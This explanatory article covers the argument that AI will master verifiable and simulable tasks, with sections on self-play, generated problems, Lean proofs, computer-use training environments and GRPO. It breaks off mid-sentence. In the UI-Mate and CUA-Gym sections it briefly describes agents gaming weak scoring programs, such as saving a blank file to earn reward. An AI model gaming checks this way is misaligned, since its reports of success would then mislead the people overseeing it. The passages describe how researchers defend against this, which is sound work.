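# Verifiable and simulable tasks: unlimited training data and the argument that AI will solve them

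## The claim and the terms it uses

A verifiable task is one whose answers a computer program can check. A simulable task is one in which a program can compute the consequences of each action, so that a learner can practise without acting in the real world. Several prominent AI researchers hold that AI systems will get good at such tasks first, because a system can practise them as often as its owners will pay for, with no new examples from people. Some make the stronger claim that AI will eventually solve every such task that has a solution.

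Sudoku is an example of a task whose answers are easier to check than to find. The solver has to fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. That usually means trying digits and backtracking when they lead to contradictions. Checking a finished grid takes only 27 tests, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the printed clues are unchanged. The gap widens on larger grids. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that solving a sudoku takes exponential time (each fixed increase in size multiplies the work), while checking one takes polynomial time, which grows far more slowly. A computer can therefore keep guessing and checking without anyone giving it a solved puzzle.

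### Terms

The program that runs the 27 tests is a verifier, a procedure that takes a task and a proposed answer and returns a judgement on whether, or how far, the answer is right. Verifiers can be crude. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the verifier used for one training method only checks whether the correct answer appears as a standalone number somewhere in a model's output. It gives the output 1 if the number is there and 0 if not. The number given to an attempt is called its reward. An attempt, or "rollout" in the technical literature, is one complete try at a task by a model.

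A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each action. Software that moves chess pieces and enforces the rules is a perfect simulator, because the rules define chess completely. A flight simulator is an approximate one. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as success, unless the rules already do, as in chess. An environment combines a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a reward so that a model can attempt the task repeatedly. For sudoku, the starting state is the printed puzzle, the actions are writing and erasing digits, and the reward is 1 for a valid grid.

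Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by making actions more likely when they led to higher reward. Fortune (2026) says this usually happens in a game or simulator, where the model acts, receives feedback on whether the action helped towards a goal, and improves by trial and error. For language models, RL starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no RL yet. When an automatic verifier provides the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

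### How the idea developed

The idea is older than today's language models. In the short essay *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only so far as it "can verify that knowledge itself". He objected to systems that people had to correct by hand. Early chess programmers wrote rules about which moves suited which positions. The more rules they added, the more the rules interfered with one another, and programs that searched ahead overtook theirs. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, chose moves by searching through their consequences, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good. But it scored the positions at the end of its search with a formula that people had tuned and that it never tested. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did improve its own scoring function,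 which Sutton counted as a major strength.

He also pointed to a gap that later writers face too. A programmer can write down exactly what each chess move does, but nobody can do that for driving to work or for taking a bagel to a colleague's office when she may not be in.

Sutton's principle states that verification is necessary for lasting knowledge, but this does not imply that a system with a verifier will succeed.

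*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems need a source of data that improves as they do. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. In mathematics, coding and science, the paper argues, most of the material that could still improve a strong system has already been used for training or soon will be, and existing text doesn't contain discoveries that people have yet to make. Silver and Sutton propose that systems learn from experience, meaning data that a system generates by interacting with its environment. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language a computer can check. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker.

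Silver and Sutton also widen the notion of reward. An expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake, and a system that learns from such ratings cannot find strategies the expert fails to appreciate. A person who eats the cake and reports on the taste provides what they call a grounded reward, a signal that comes from the consequences of the action. Exam results, resting heart rate and carbon dioxide levels would also qualify. This extends the claim well beyond puzzles, to tasks where checking an answer means waiting for real-world results. Silver and Sutton concede that a new drug still needs trials that cannot be finished overnight, and that earlier game-playing systems, though strong, never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems.

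Silver has made the claim more strongly on his own. In *The Era of Experience*, the abstract of a talk, Silver (2025) calls the transition "inevitable". In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel and self-taught systems to a renewable one, and says these systems can go on learning "forever, without limit". He has a stake in being right because he left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence.

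The boldest version appeared in July 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post by a researcher who had worked on language models at Google and OpenAI, puts forward a "verifier's law" in two sentences. In the first he claims that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". In the second he claims that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". "Proportional" is loose, since neither quantity has a unit, but Wei does spell out what makes a task verifiable:

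1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: a verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the verifier can rank many solutions to one problem, where a pass-or-fail test would only sort them into two heaps.

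He lists these properties because a neural network learns most when it can take many gradient steps (small adjustments to its internal numbers) and each step carries a lot of signal. Speed and scale determine the number of steps, and the other three properties determine the signal. Speed and scale can limit training in practice. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), a paper on adding penalties to reinforcement learning, the graphics processor that trains the model sat nearly idle while the proof checker, running on ordinary processors, worked through each step. Adding more checkers would have helped there, but adding more training hardware would not have.

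*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where people irreducibly disagree about which answers are right. If two reasonable judges give the same essay opposite marks, a program that always gives that essay the same verdict has to contradict one of them.

Wei admits that most AI benchmarks lack the fifth property, because each answer is either right or wrong, and he suggests averaging the pass-or-fail results over many questions. This gives a model a graded score, but it doesn't show which of two wrong answers to the same question was closer to correct.

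One problem with all five properties, which Wei takes from Google's AlphaEvolve system, is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Anyone can check that a proposed packing fits and compare it with others by the size of the outer hexagon. Wei believes that AI will solve any solvable problem with these properties "in the next few years". *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a page that collects several of his essays, repeats the argument under the milder name "verifier's rule" and extends it beyond computing. He argues that AI would eventually find the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, or the best car body for a fast quarter-mile, if people first build systems that measure the results quickly and at scale.

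*Verifiability*, a November 2025 note by Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is about which jobs computers will take over. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor was whether a programmer could specify the job as explicit rules, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that now it is whether a machine can verify the result, because training can then search for a program that nobody knows how to write. He says the training environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

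"Efficient" covers Wei's speed and scale. Karpathy adds resetting, which Wei could leave out because his puzzles are easy to restart. "Rewardable" is a weaker requirement than Wei's. One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable task is maximising the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that time, although there is no correct answer to agree on. Progress on unverifiable tasks, he says, must depend on imitation or on skills carrying over from other tasks, "fingers crossed". He expects a "jagged" frontier, with rapid progress in mathematics and code and slower progress in creative and strategic work.

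Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview in the journal *Daedalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he gives three tests for choosing scientific problems that suit current AI techniques. The problem should amount to a search through an enormous space of combinations. There should be enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can generate more, and ideally both. The problem should also have a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a physical system.

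Hassabis and Wei differ on the second test. Wei requires only a verifier, because he treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an environment for reinforcement learning. Hassabis also wants something to guide the search. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, far too many to check one by one. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, learned which shapes were plausible from human data, about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Hassabis is also more guarded about the outcome, and suspects that some problems are "not tractable" in a practical amount of time without, say, a quantum computer.

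### Tasks that are easier, about as hard, or harder to check

Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. He argues that the same is true of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which a layperson can try out in minutes, though they are more likely to notice a broken button than a security hole. Another example is BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Finding an answer may mean browsing hundreds of sites, while checking a proposed one may take a few direct searches. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured the difference between searching and checking by counting tool calls, the separate requests that a model makes to a search engine or other program. Checking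 took fewer calls than searching on most of the tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder. On one benchmark with fairly simple searches, the two were about equally difficult.

Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. A person checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less has to add them again. Some data-processing programs are similar, because following another programmer's code takes as long as writing it from scratch.

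Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Writing an essay full of factual claims can take less time than checking them all. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

A task can become easier to check if somebody does work in advance. The numerical answer to a competition mathematics problem is hard to check on its own. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, considers checking it nearly as hard as solving the problem, because the number alone reveals little about whether the reasoning was sound. Once an answer key exists, checking means comparing two numbers. Similarly, a test suite lets the verifier check a program by running it on prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones, instead of reading the code line by line. For some tasks, advance work helps only partly. If the task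 is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, but a correct answer may be missing from it.

The preparation takes work, but it is worthwhile because a developer does it once and can then check any number of attempts with very little effort. The diet has no such advantage, since the only way to write the answer key is to run the trial.

Kim calls answer keys and prepared tests privileged information, because the verifier uses them during training but they will often be unavailable when the model is used. Sudoku needs none, because a program can check any grid at any time using only the rules. But if a mathematics problem has an answer key, somebody has already solved it, and there is little point in having a model rediscover the answer. The training is meant to produce a skill that also works on problems without a key.

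This sorting resembles an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. If the two were equal, every problem that is quick to check in this sense would also be quick to solve. Wei distinguishes his rule from that question, writing that it does not specify how much time an AI system would need to solve a given problem.

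### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the reasoning as a list of premises. Assembled from what they wrote, it goes like this:

1. A verifier or a simulator yields unlimited attempts at a task.
2. Rewards on those attempts produce learning.
3. The learning continues until the system solves the task.
4. The verifier measures what people actually want.
5. The simulator, where the task uses one, matches the world.

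Sudoku satisfies the fourth premise by construction, since a valid grid is exactly what the player wants, and it doesn't need the fifth, because the grid doesn't represent anything in the world. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise for a health assistant whose reward is a lower resting heart rate. It depends on the fifth for a robot that practises in software before it touches a real object. Sutton's remark about driving to work was an early warning about the fifth premise.

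These premises can support two conclusions, one much weaker than the other. The weaker conclusion is that AI improves faster on verifiable and simulable tasks than on others. It requires the first two premises, and the fourth and fifth must hold well enough that higher rewards usually mean better work. It doesn't require the third, because verifiable tasks could still be far ahead of the rest even if learning stalled at a pass rate of 80 per cent on every one of them. Karpathy argues for this conclusion in his note, as does Wei in the first sentence of his law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also seems more confident about verifiable tasks than about others. In *Ingest*, a reader's second-hand summary of an interview with Amodei, zby reports that he is nearly certain about coding and mathematics but acknowledges uncertainty about tasks such as writing novels.

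The strong conclusion, the second sentence of Wei's law, is that AI will solve all such tasks that are possible to solve. It depends on every premise holding for every task, and most heavily on the third premise. It is also hard to test, because a task that stays unsolved for ten years does not refute a claim that AI will solve it someday. Wei's forecast of "the next few years" is easier to test because it has a rough deadline, but it covers only problems with all five of his properties.

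## How a simulator or verifier produces training data

The argument's first premise is that a verifier or simulator allows unlimited attempts. This matters because the other main source of training data, public text written by people, is finite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that forecasts AI progress, estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average about four-fifths of an English word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and projects that language models will use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

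In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Then other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate again by two to five. The size of the stock therefore depends on training methods as well as on how much people have written. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop when the stock runs out, and they name synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate, as one remedy. As of 2024, they wrote, such data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields like mathematics and coding. A computer can check much of the work in both fields.

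When a task has a verifier or simulator, the number of attempts that can be generated for training depends on computing power. Researchers have made training data this way from games, generated puzzles, formal mathematics and ordinary software.

### Self-play

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's early Go programs began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, began with random moves and knew only the rules. It learned by self-play, in which a system produces its own data by playing against copies of itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four stages:

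1. Search: a neural network looks at the position and outputs a probability for every move, plus a value that estimates who will win. The program then explores 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
2. Game: the program picks a move according to how often the search visited it. It does this for both players until the game ends.
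3. Result: the rules determine the winner. The program labels every position in the game +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Update: training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and its value gets closer to the actual result. The updated network then guides the next round of searches.

The update minimises the quantity

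l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result, v is the network's value, π is the list of move probabilities from the search, and p is the network's own list. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the player had lost, it would have been 1.44, and the correction would have been larger. The second term moves p towards π. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent and the search spent 60 per cent of its visits on it, the update raises the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small so that it doesn't just memorise its games.

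The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the finished network scored 3,055 when it played the move it rated highest without searching, and 5,185 when it searched first. The network can therefore always learn by imitating a stronger player, which is the same network with search. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improves the program slightly, which makes the next games better training material.

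Self-play also removes the need to find suitable opponents. A beginner who only plays champions loses every game and learns little from the results, but a network that plays a copy of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength.

DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero. It used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi but trained a separate network for each. The table combines the AlphaGo Zero results with those from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

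| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100 wins against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 89 wins, 11 losses against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
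| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on scoring rules and search tricks specific to their games. DeepMind later ran longer matches between AlphaZero and these two programs, with more thinking time. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo.

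AlphaZero's chess run averaged about 1,360 games a second. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to produce the training data by playing these games, and only 64 chips, of a newer generation, to train the networks.

DeepMind also tested whether human games would have been better training material by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert players' moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

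### Problems generated together with their answers

Most tasks have no opponent to supply problems, so the problems need another source. One way to generate them is to choose the answer first. For example, a program can pick the numbers 3 and −5, multiply out (x − 3)(x + 5), and print the equation x² + 2x − 15 = 0 for the model to solve. The program doesn't have to solve the equation because it started with the solutions.

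Reasoning Gym, an open-source library released in 2025, contains more than 100 generators of this general kind, covering algebra, logic, graph theory and simple games. Each generator comes with a verifier, and a developer can make the problems harder by changing settings such as the number of digits or the size of a grid. Some generators make up a random problem first and then run an ordinary algorithm to find the answer, such as the shortest route through a network of cities.

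*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) breaks an environment of this type into four pieces of code. An input sampler draws random valid inputs, and an output mapper computes the one correct output for each. A problem descriptor writes the task in words, and a verifier compares the model's answer with the computed output. The sampler can run indefinitely, so one environment can supply unlimited problems.

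AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from 2024 for olympiad geometry, doesn't even need anyone to choose what kind of theorem to generate. It works in this order:

1. A program draws a random diagram of points, lines and circles.
2. A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry until it can derive nothing new.
3. For each fact it has derived, the program works backwards to find which parts of the diagram the proof used.
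4. Those parts become the premises of a problem, the fact becomes the thing to prove, and the chain of deductions becomes the proof.

Suppose the diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The engine deduces that the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal. The proof uses D, but the theorem can be stated without it: if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles opposite them. AlphaGeometry therefore removes D from the problem and makes drawing it the first step of the proof.

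These extra points are the hard part of many olympiad problems, because the deduction engine can only reason about points already in the diagram. DeepMind trained a language model on about 100 million generated theorems and proofs, none of them written by people. About 9 million of the proofs needed an extra construction, and the model learned to suggest points for the engine to use. The method needs a good deduction engine, because it can only produce theorems that the engine can prove once the diagram is complete.

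### Formal proof

Few branches of mathematics have an engine that can derive so much automatically, but a computer can check a proof in any branch if somebody writes it in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for this purpose. A theorem and its proof are both code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts with that statement as the goal. The first step might use the definition of even to write the two numbers as 2m and 2n. The goal is now to find a number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. The next step sets k = m + n, and a routine for simple algebra confirms that the two sides match. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. If a step is invalid, Lean returns an error.

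Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a game in which the positions are the remaining goals, the moves are proof steps, and the player wins by clearing every goal. AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton use as their main example, treats proving as this kind of game. DeepMind first used a language model to translate large numbers of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, using a method modelled on AlphaZero. Lean's check provided the reward, and training on the successful proofs improved the next search.

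The translation step doesn't need to be perfect. If the language model drops the word "positive" from a problem, the Lean version may be false or much easier than the original, but it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practice proving or disproving. A mistranslation would matter a great deal if someone wanted the answer to the original problem, because Lean would certify an answer to a different one. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.

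Every game of Go has a winner, so even two weak players produce a winning side to learn from, but a theorem prover can try a hard problem a million times without finding a proof to learn from.

### Software and computer tasks

Programming tasks can also come with their answers. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) describes how several projects do this. SWE-smith has a language model rewrite functions in working software so that they contain bugs. The task is to fix the bugs, and the software's own tests check whether a fix works. R2E-Gym instead starts from real changes that programmers made to their code.

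CUA-Gym is for computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A task for such an agent needs an instruction, a computer set up in the right starting state, and a program that scores the result, and all three must be consistent with each other. If the instruction is to reply to Anna's email about the budget, the inbox must contain exactly one such email, and the scoring program must check the place where the mail application stores its replies.

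Wang and colleagues divide this work among AI agents. A generator agent writes one script that builds the starting state and another that produces the finished state. A discriminator agent then writes the scoring program. It can see the instruction and the two resulting machines, but not the generator's scripts. The researchers separate these jobs because an agent doing both would tend to check whether its own construction steps had happened rather than whether the task was done. A third agent has the pair try again until the scoring program can distinguish the finished state from the starting state.

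A task that passes this loop can still be ambiguous or impossible, so the researchers have language models vote on how clear and difficult it is and how easy it would be to cheat on. They also have a strong "teacher" model attempt it.

Real websites require logins, limit the number of requests and can't return to an earlier state on command, so the researchers also had the agents write 94 imitation web applications for practice. A developer can load any starting state into them, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox, a project near its deadline or a backlog of hundreds of messages. Many attempts can run at once without interfering with each other. With 16 desktop applications, the collection has 110 environments and 32,112 tasks.

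Training on part of this collection raised a smaller model from 54.5 to 62.1 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and a larger one from 62.2 to 72.6 per cent. On WebArena, whose websites were not among the 94 imitations, the smaller model gained 3.7 percentage points and the larger one 2.0. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the models imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. They ran the largest experiments only once because of the cost, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

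*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on another computer-use agent, turns the comparison of the two states into a formal rule. If R is the scoring program, E₀ the starting state and E* a reference end state in which the task is complete, then every task must satisfy

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

The first condition excludes tasks that reward an agent for doing nothing, and the second excludes tasks that give no reward even for the reference solution. Both checks are automatic and take little compute, because no agent has to attempt the task.

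But the rule tests only two of the many possible end states. If the task is to export a report as a PDF, for example, the scoring program might only check that a file called report.pdf exists. It would correctly give 0 to the starting state, which has no such file, and 1 to the reference state, which does. An agent could still earn the reward by saving a blank page under that name. The Tencent team therefore adds two tests. One changes a successful end state into a plausible failure, such as the blank page, and requires the scoring program to reject it. The other completes the task in a different legitimate way and requires the program to accept it. These tests still cover only the mistakes and alternatives that a person or model thought to try.

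### Many problems, few skills

An unlimited number of problems doesn't necessarily mean an unlimited amount to learn from them. For example, there are 8.1 × 10^39 ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers to multiply, and each pair has one right answer that a computer can find almost instantly. Listing all the pairs at a trillion a second would take about 2.6 × 10^20 years, which is billions of times the age of the universe.

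All of these multiplication problems teach the same skill. The learner has to know the products of single digits, put each result in the right column, carry, and add. Someone who can do this reliably will learn almost nothing from another problem, and no amount of multiplication practice will teach them to prove a theorem or find a bug.

Millions of games can have the same limitation. AlphaGo Zero multiplied its data by eight by rotating and reflecting each Go position. AlphaZero didn't use these copies and still won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero in DeepMind's later matches. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network that AlphaZero trained on shogi can't play Go well. That is weak evidence about how much the two games have in common, because the shogi network takes a nine-by-nine board as input and has 11,259 possible moves, while the Go network takes a 19-by-19 board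 and has 362. But it does show that the variety in AlphaZero's training came both from self-play, which generated tens of millions of games, and from people, who supplied the three sets of rules.

Computer-use data can also grow without gaining much variety. UI-Mate's setup code changes the wallpaper, the desktop layout and the position of sidebars, which keeps an agent from relying on where a button usually appears. This makes the agent more dependable at a task without adding new tasks. The Tencent team separately keeps a tree of capabilities for each application and generates more tasks where the tree has gaps.

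Wang and colleagues tried to measure the value of variety. They trained three copies of a model to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- 3,000 attempts in 10 environments
- 3,000 attempts in 80 environments
- 6,000 attempts in 80 environments

Going from 10 to 80 environments with the same number of attempts improved results modestly, and doubling the attempts in the 80 environments improved them considerably more. This suggests that the number of environments and the number of attempts both matter. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that more attempts alone can't replace more environments, because they never trained a model on 6,000 attempts in 10 environments.

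Xiang and colleagues found an easier way to add variety by joining existing environments. If one environment outputs a list and another takes a list as input, a program can pass the first one's output to the second. Each step has one correct output, so a computer can still check the combined task. The combined environment can be joined to others in the same way.

For example, start with the list 7, 2, 9. One environment sorts it into 2, 7, 9. Another removes the first number, leaving 7, 9. A third adds up what remains and gets 16. Xiang and colleagues turn chains like this into four types of problem:

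- Sequential: the model carries out the steps in order and reports every intermediate result. The reward is the share of steps it gets right before its first mistake, so a model that sorts correctly and then removes the wrong number earns one third.
- Parallel: the model solves several unrelated problems in one answer and earns the average of their scores.
- Sort: the model sees the starting list, the final 16 and the three steps in jumbled order, and has to find an order that works. Removing the first number before sorting would give 11.
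- Select: the model also has to leave out steps that don't belong in the chain.

The last two ask for something that none of the original environments taught, which is working out a procedure from its result.

The researchers started with 300 environments and tested the models on six benchmarks they had not used for training. For one model with 14 billion parameters, training on separate environments raised the average score from 48.2 to 48.8, and training on combined ones raised it to 51.3. For another model of the same size, the score rose from 58.8 to 60.1 with separate environments and to 61.1 with combined ones. All the training runs used the same number of problems.

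The distinction between quantity and variety is clearer in a smaller model, which scored 49.2 before training. Training on 50 separate environments raised its score to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it only to 50.4. Training on combinations of environments raised it to 50.8 with 50 environments and to 51.9 with all 300. The separate environments were easier and so produced higher rewards during training, which means a developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the worse method.

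Longer chains did not always raise the average score. In a test with only sequential problems, it was 50.8 for chains of two steps, 51.2 for five and 50.7 for six. These differences are too small to establish that five is the best length. Length could become a problem, though, because the rewards show that the model completed a smaller share of each chain as the chains grew.

Combining environments extends the range of skills a model can learn, but that range is still limited by the environments included. Chains of sorting, filtering and adding, however elaborate, will never require a model to know how a spreadsheet program stores its formulas unless somebody adds an environment that involves such a program.

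### What new environments cost

A person or a model still has to write the environments. The rules of chess are short and long settled. For office software, Wang and colleagues report that writing one task by hand, with its starting state and scoring program, takes hours of expert work, and that each new application needs its own setup and checks. They call the supply of verifiable data "the rate-limiting factor for agent capability" in mathematics, software engineering and other fields where this kind of training has worked. Scores in their experiments were still rising at about 12,000 tasks, the most they tried, which fits that view.

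CUA-Gym's 32,112 tasks are few compared with the millions of games that AlphaZero played in an afternoon. But they are more than any of the five other recent collections for computer-use agents that Wang and colleagues compare them with, which have between 600 and 17,000 tasks each. One of the five covers 193 environments to CUA-Gym's 110, but it uses a model to score the results, while CUA-Gym uses a program.

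Making the same collection of 32,112 tasks by hand, at four hours per task, would take roughly 128,000 hours, or 64 years of full-time work for one person. At 50 dollars an hour, that would cost about 6.4 million dollars, which large AI companies could afford. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and predicted that this would reverse if data became the bottleneck. But the tasks would cover only 110 environments, and people use many thousands of programs at work.

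This is why both teams have AI agents do the writing, and why Xiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write candidates for their 300 environments. Automation replaces most of the labour with computing, but the Tencent team warns that it favours tasks that are easy to set up, so it produces many short tasks in a single application and few long ones across several.

Automatic checking also favours tasks that existing models can do. CUA-Gym confirms that a task is solvable by having a teacher model solve it. If the teacher fails every time, the developers can't easily tell whether the task is hard or broken. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because the rules of chess remain valid however strong the players become. The Tencent team tries to supply the missing tasks with recordings of people doing real work, which brings back some of the human labour that automatic generation was supposed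 to replace.

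## How pass-or-fail rewards train a model

Unlimited attempts help only if a model can learn from them, and the argument's second premise is that it can. AlphaGo Zero's search produced better move probabilities for it to learn from at every position. A language model, however, may write several pages of reasoning to answer a mathematics question and receive only a 1 or a 0.

### From a reward to an update

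A language model writes one token at a time. Each time, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same question in many ways, some right and some wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more probable.

The usual method is the policy gradient. "Policy" is the technical word for the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and here the actions are tokens. The formula is

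∇J = E[(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

J is the average reward, x is the question, y is an attempt, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and R is the attempt's reward. The symbol ∇ means the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest, E means an average over attempts, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward on that question. For each attempt, the computer calculates the parameter change that would make that attempt more probable and multiplies it by R − b. This makes an attempt more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

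The formula uses only the verifier's output, so the verifier can be any program, and the model doesn't need to see example solutions. A model that learns by imitation has to match an example solution token by token, but this formula rewards any solution that reaches the right answer.

The drawback is that the reward applies to the whole attempt. If a model takes a pointless detour and still gets the right answer, the update makes the detour more probable too. This error averages out only over many attempts, when the detour appears about as often in failures as in successes.

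### Scoring attempts against each other

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written attempt. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its job is difficult because a model may notice a mistake halfway through and change course. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score, called its advantage, that depends on how the others did:

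advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model tries eight times to solve x² + 2x − 15 = 0. Two attempts reach the solutions, 3 and −5, and six get a sign wrong. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards each success and more weakly away from each failure.

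If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. In the experiments in Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the update stopped pushing a token's probability up once it had risen by 28 per cent, and stopped pushing it down once it had fallen by 20 per cent.

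GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two on a mathematics benchmark. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how much a group teaches. With pass-or-fail rewards, the update points from the average failed attempt towards the average successful one, and the group's standard deviation scales it. For k successes in G attempts, that factor is

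σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the standard deviation of the rewards across eight attempts is 0.50 for four successes, 0.43 for two and 0.33 for one. A problem solved once in eight attempts therefore has about two-thirds of the weight of a problem solved four times.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the factor becomes σ². A problem solved in one of eight attempts then gets only 44 per cent of the weight of a problem solved in half of them. The division therefore shifts training towards very hard and very easy problems. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 problems, using one adjustable number per problem in place of a language model. GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter to 99 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Dr. GRPO. The simulation checks the formulas, but it can't show which variant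 trains a better language model, because learning to solve one problem had no effect on the others.

### How much one result can convey

A group of eight teaches something only if its results are mixed. For a pass rate p, the chance of that is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. The information in each result also depends on p. If a model nearly always fails, another failure is hardly news. The binary entropy gives the most that a pass-or-fail result can convey on average, in bits:

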